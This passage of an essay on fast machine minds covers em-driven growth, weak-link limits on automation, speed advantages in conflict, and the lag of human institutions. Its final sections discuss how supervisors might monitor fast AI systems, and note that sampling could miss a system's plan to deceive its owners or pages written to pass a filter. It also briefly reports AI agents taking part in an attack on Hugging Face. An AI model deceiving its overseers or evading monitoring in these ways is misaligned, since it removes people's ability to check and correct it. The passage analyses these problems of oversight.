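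The economist Bryan Caplan called the one-month doubling time Hanson's "single craziest claim", according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*. He thought something as simple as zoning could prevent it, and expected shortages of natural resources and suitable land. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied that standard models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and that growth has twice before jumped more than 50-fold in less than one doubling time of the older economy. That precedent is loose, because the farming economy took 900 years to double. Caplan's objection is also loose, because he does not say how much zoning or scarce land would slow growth.

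Hanson expected emulations to arrive long before other kinds of human-level AI, which he thought would take two to four centuries at past rates of progress. Language models have since improved much faster than that. But his argument about growth applies to any worker that a factory can produce and an employer can copy, not only to emulations made from brain scans.

### Explosive growth from average workers

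In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against expecting growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate for a rich economy. They gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen by the end of this century.

One of their models shows how little intelligence this would take. It assumes no technological progress, no further improvement in computer chips, and AI workers only as productive as the average American. Output depends on the number of workers, L, human or digital, and the stock of other capital, K:

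output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3.

A is a constant. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and invests it in more AI workers and more capital. If each AI worker costs c dollars in computing and electricity, growth exceeds 30% a year when

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7).

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that, with 2023 chips, hardware matching the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, growth would exceed 30% if the economy saved at least a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

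The result depends heavily on cost, and the estimate leaves out robot bodies, which many jobs would require. If the bodies doubled the cost to $30,000, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow by about 18% a year. To reach 30%, it would have to save almost a third. The model also assumes that AI can replace workers throughout the economy and that nothing else, such as land or minerals, becomes scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu list physical bottlenecks and regulation among the main uncertainties, although they doubt that regulation could hold growth down without lasting cooperation between countries.

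This model includes neither great speed nor superhuman ability. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu considered an intelligence explosion implausible but were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They thus expect one of the main effects of an intelligence explosion without the explosion, though they attribute it to the number of AI workers.

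### How a small slow sector limits growth

Growth economists' strong objection to such forecasts is that an economy needs many different tasks and can't make up for a shortage of one with a surplus of another. Charles Jones of Stanford (not Benjamin Jones, who modelled AI's effect on research) calls the scarce tasks "weak links". In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he points out that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. His best-known illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986 even though the rest of the shuttle was far more complex.

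Suppose 95% of an economy's spending goes on tasks that fast machines can do, and output of these doubles every year. The other 5% goes on tasks that only people can do, and output of these grows by 2% a year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task, is 0.5, output after t years is

Y = 1 / (0.95/2ᵗ + 0.05/1.02ᵗ),

which has the same form as Amdahl's law. The table also shows what happens if the slow tasks start at 30% of spending.

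| Year | Growth that year, 5% slow | Output, 5% slow (start = 1) | Growth that year, 30% slow | Output, 30% slow (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1.9 | 55% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 72% | 6.0 | 25% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 41% | 13 | 9% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4% | 24 | 2% | 4.1 |

With only 5% of tasks slow, growth falls from 91% to 4% within ten years and then settles at 2%. By then the slow tasks take up 98% of spending, because everything else has become so cheap. Doubling the machines' speed again would make almost no difference. But output has still risen 24-fold, compared with 22% at the old growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that bottlenecks can stop growth from staying explosive but still allow several explosive years if automation happens quickly.

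The example leaves out workers moving from the automated tasks to the slow ones, which would raise the limit. It also treats the slow tasks as permanently slow. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lets machines take over more tasks as technology improves. It builds on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which concluded that bottlenecks may restrain growth but that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas.

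Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

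Their account of the past matters more for Chalmers's claim than their forecasts do. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, about 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Making an AI system faster at what it can already do is like improving the machines of 1950. Most of the gain comes from automating new tasks, which usually requires more ability.

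The machines in Chalmers's fallback could already do every mental task, so only physical work and work that people wanted a person to do would hold them back. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will first direct human labourers, then run factories staffed by robots, and eventually build with machines on a very small scale. It predicts that physical industry will speed up later than AI and more slowly at first, but that the amount of physical labour might eventually double within days or weeks. Better robots could therefore remove many of the slow tasks, but they wouldn't remove people's preference for a human priest or footballer.

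Forecasts differ mainly over how soon that would happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to economists treating weak links as a serious constraint. In discussing Jones and Tonetti's paper, it quotes figures of 4% extra output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary. The results also depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation, with infinite income in 2060 under one assumption and barely faster growth in 2075 under another.

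History offers some support for the lower forecasts. A participant in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* notes that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed the material world without causing explosive growth. But each left people with many tasks that no machine could do, so these examples of partial automation are poor evidence about machines that can do everything people can.

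Rapid growth might also make society as a whole more intelligent. In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Hanson objected that cultural and economic development would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson was ignoring time, since development on that scale had taken about 100,000 years and Hanson gave no argument that it would go so much faster. Hanson's economy of ems suggests such an argument. By his figures, the world economy has doubled fewer than 30 times in those 100,000 years, and an economy that doubled every month would match that in less than two and a half years. But the comparison overstates how far an em society would advance, because Hanson expects much of its growth to come from making more ems, and adding workers with the same ideas wouldn't produce an advance like the one from foraging to modern science.

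### Acting before an opponent can respond

Speed can matter more in a conflict than in an economy, because the outcome of a conflict often depends on who acts first. Suppose a company's security team takes an hour to notice an intrusion, decide what to do and act. In that hour, an attacker who takes an hour over each step completes one step, while an equally skilled attacker who works ten times as fast completes ten. The team is then responding to a situation that no longer exists, even if none of the ten steps was cleverer than a human expert's. Similarly, a chess player who could make two moves every turn would beat much better opponents.

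Sandberg gives an example from before computers. An empire can't hold a rebellious province if its army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to dig in and raise an army of their own. Emperors often dealt with this by giving local governors the power to respond.

Delays in automated trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Part of that value comes from getting orders into the queue ahead of competitors who have the same information and similar strategies. He warns that when the fastest competitor takes everything, competitors neglect quality and safety to be faster.

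Fast traders can also make mistakes quickly. In 2013 oil prices jumped after traders mistook an Israeli military tweet about the 1973 Yom Kippur War for current news. Checking the news would have taken too long, and once prices were moving, even a trader who knew the truth could lose money by ignoring the movement. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of their losses. The fall in the main futures market ended after an automatic five-second pause, which was too short for most people to work out what was happening but long enough for trading programs to stop reacting to one another. The programs had no deep understanding of the economy, and the episode gave none of their owners lasting control of the market.

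Weak links increase these dangers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that speeding up the economy requires machines to take over nearly all the essential tasks, but disrupting just one can do great harm. Jones's example is a bad actor who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A fast system with a narrow range of skills could therefore be dangerous long before it could transform the economy.

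In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated network attack that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. An attacker with human skill and ten times human speed would need two hours, so it could start after the defenders had gone home and finish long before they returned. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking would take 72 seconds, though waiting for the network to respond would take longer.

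A simulation of this kind can show whether a model can carry out a long attack, but not whether an attacker would gain a lasting advantage. Real defenders repair the weakness, change passwords and restore lost data, and they may have equally fast AI systems. An attacker gains a lasting advantage only by doing damage that nobody can undo, or by using brief access to gain a stronger position elsewhere.

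A lead in speed also ends when rivals obtain similar machines. Suppose one country obtains minds that run 1,000 times as fast as people, and its rival obtains them three months later. The first country has 250 subjective years to plan in that time but only three months to build. Its lead might decide a contest over software, where plans take effect almost at once, but matter much less in a contest over ships and missiles. If its economy also doubled every month, it would have grown eightfold by the time the rival caught up on speed. Rapid growth, which depends mostly on the number of workers, is therefore more likely than quick reactions to give a country lasting power.

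Speed could also concentrate power within a society. Leaders today have to delegate because one person can't keep track of everything. Hanson expects fast managers to supervise more people, and he thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems because a ruler can run faster than everyone else. He also expects em speeds to cluster at levels, each about eight times faster than the one below, which would form a class system with the fastest at the top. A ruler one level above the officials would have about eight hours to consider each hour of their work. This effect needs no extra intelligence, and it would be hard to achieve just by adding assistants, because the ruler would still have to read what they write.

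### Laws and institutions at human speed

A law that takes two years to pass takes 2,000 subjective years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. An inspector who visits such a system once a week gives it 19 subjective years to think between visits. These differences in speed result in what Sandberg calls a "cybernetic gap", where a process changes faster than anyone can control it, and an "ethical gap", where it changes too fast for the people who are supposed to decide what it should aim for.

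Late corrections can be worse than none. Someone who reacts too slowly when steering a boat will turn too far, then too far back, so the boat swings from side to side even though each turn might have been right a moment earlier. Sandberg applies the same reasoning to government. A society has layers that change at different rates, from the constitution, which changes most slowly, to laws, and then to policies and fashions. The slow layers can guide the fast ones only while the people in charge can see what is happening in the fast layers. He suggests that the financial crisis may have happened partly because regulators didn't understand new financial products.

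In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended.

Automatic rules can close part of the gap. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices or volumes move in ways the exchange specified in advance. Sandberg points out that such rules can miss dangers their designers did not describe, and so create a false sense of security. People can also decide in advance what to do in an emergency, as with Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains without waiting for an official. Both methods work best for familiar emergencies, but a fast mind that makes plans may cause emergencies that people have not seen before.

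Governments could also automate some of their decisions. Sandberg thinks this would suit routine, well-defined cases, such as checking whether an application meets fixed criteria. But officials might come to prefer rules a machine can apply, and citizens might face decisions nobody can explain. Faster AI overseers might watch fast AI workers, but people would then have to trust overseers whose decisions they couldn't follow in real time either.

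More thinking time doesn't always improve an urgent decision. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. An adviser running at 1,000 times human speed would have 83 subjective hours in those five minutes, but it would spend them studying the same few radar readings. If a human leader had to make the final choice, they would still have less than five minutes. Sandberg notes that drone pilots already face this pressure, because they are both the slowest part of the system and the part with moral responsibility.

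The mismatch between laws and fast minds is most serious where thoughts lead immediately to actions, as in trading, programming and hacking. A fast mind that wants to build a chemical plant still has to buy land and pour concrete, which gives inspectors months to notice. Human institutions could therefore keep some control over the physical economy even after losing track of what happens inside computers. They would have less control in an economy that doubled every month, because plants would be built faster than inspectors could respond.

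### Following a fast mind in slow motion

Hutter suggests that outsiders could understand a society of machine minds too fast to follow in real time by recording it and playing it back slowly, if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it. He thinks humans probably are far below it, in which case replay would not help much. But the machines in Chalmers's fallback are only a little more intelligent than people, so an expert could probably follow their recorded thoughts.

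A recording of one day in the life of a mind at 1,000 times human speed would take 1,000 days to replay at normal human speed. Viewers who watched around the clock for a year would see less than the first nine hours of that day. Hutter accepts that viewers would fall ever further behind, and that eventually no recording equipment could keep up.

More viewers could divide the work, but following one such mind continuously would take about 4,200 people, each watching different parts of the recording for 40 hours a week. A million such minds would require about 4.2 billion people. The viewers would also have to share what they saw, which is difficult if an event in one part makes sense only in light of another.

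AI systems already produce more text than anyone could read in full. At ordinary reading speed, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read the 690 million tokens that copies of Claude wrote while converting Bun. Most of that text was routine, and Sumner could judge the result by running tests instead of reading it all. Tests are much less useful for finding out whether a system has hidden aims.

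Supervisors can read a sample of what a system writes, but they can easily miss rare events. Suppose a system writes a million pages, and ten of them reveal a plan to deceive its owners. Someone who reads 10,000 randomly chosen pages has less than a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. A filter that picks out suspicious pages would improve the odds, unless the system had learned to write pages that pass it. Both methods also depend on the pages showing the system's real reasons for what it does.

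Replay is more useful with a mind that is only fast than with one that is far more intelligent. After an accident, investigators could spend months studying the few minutes that mattered and expect to understand what they found. With a superintelligence, they might not understand the decisive step however slowly they went through it. An investigation can help prevent the next failure, but it can't undo permanent harm, such as the release of a secret.

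People could instead slow the mind itself. Sandberg mentions compulsory delays on stock markets as an example of a speed limit that governments can impose. At human speed, a mind slightly more intelligent than the best human thinkers would be much like a very able colleague, and supervisors could question it between steps. There is no equally simple way to make a superintelligence less intelligent while keeping it useful. But a speed limit removes most of the advantage that owners of fast minds paid for, so each owner has a reason to break it if they expect their competitors to do the same.
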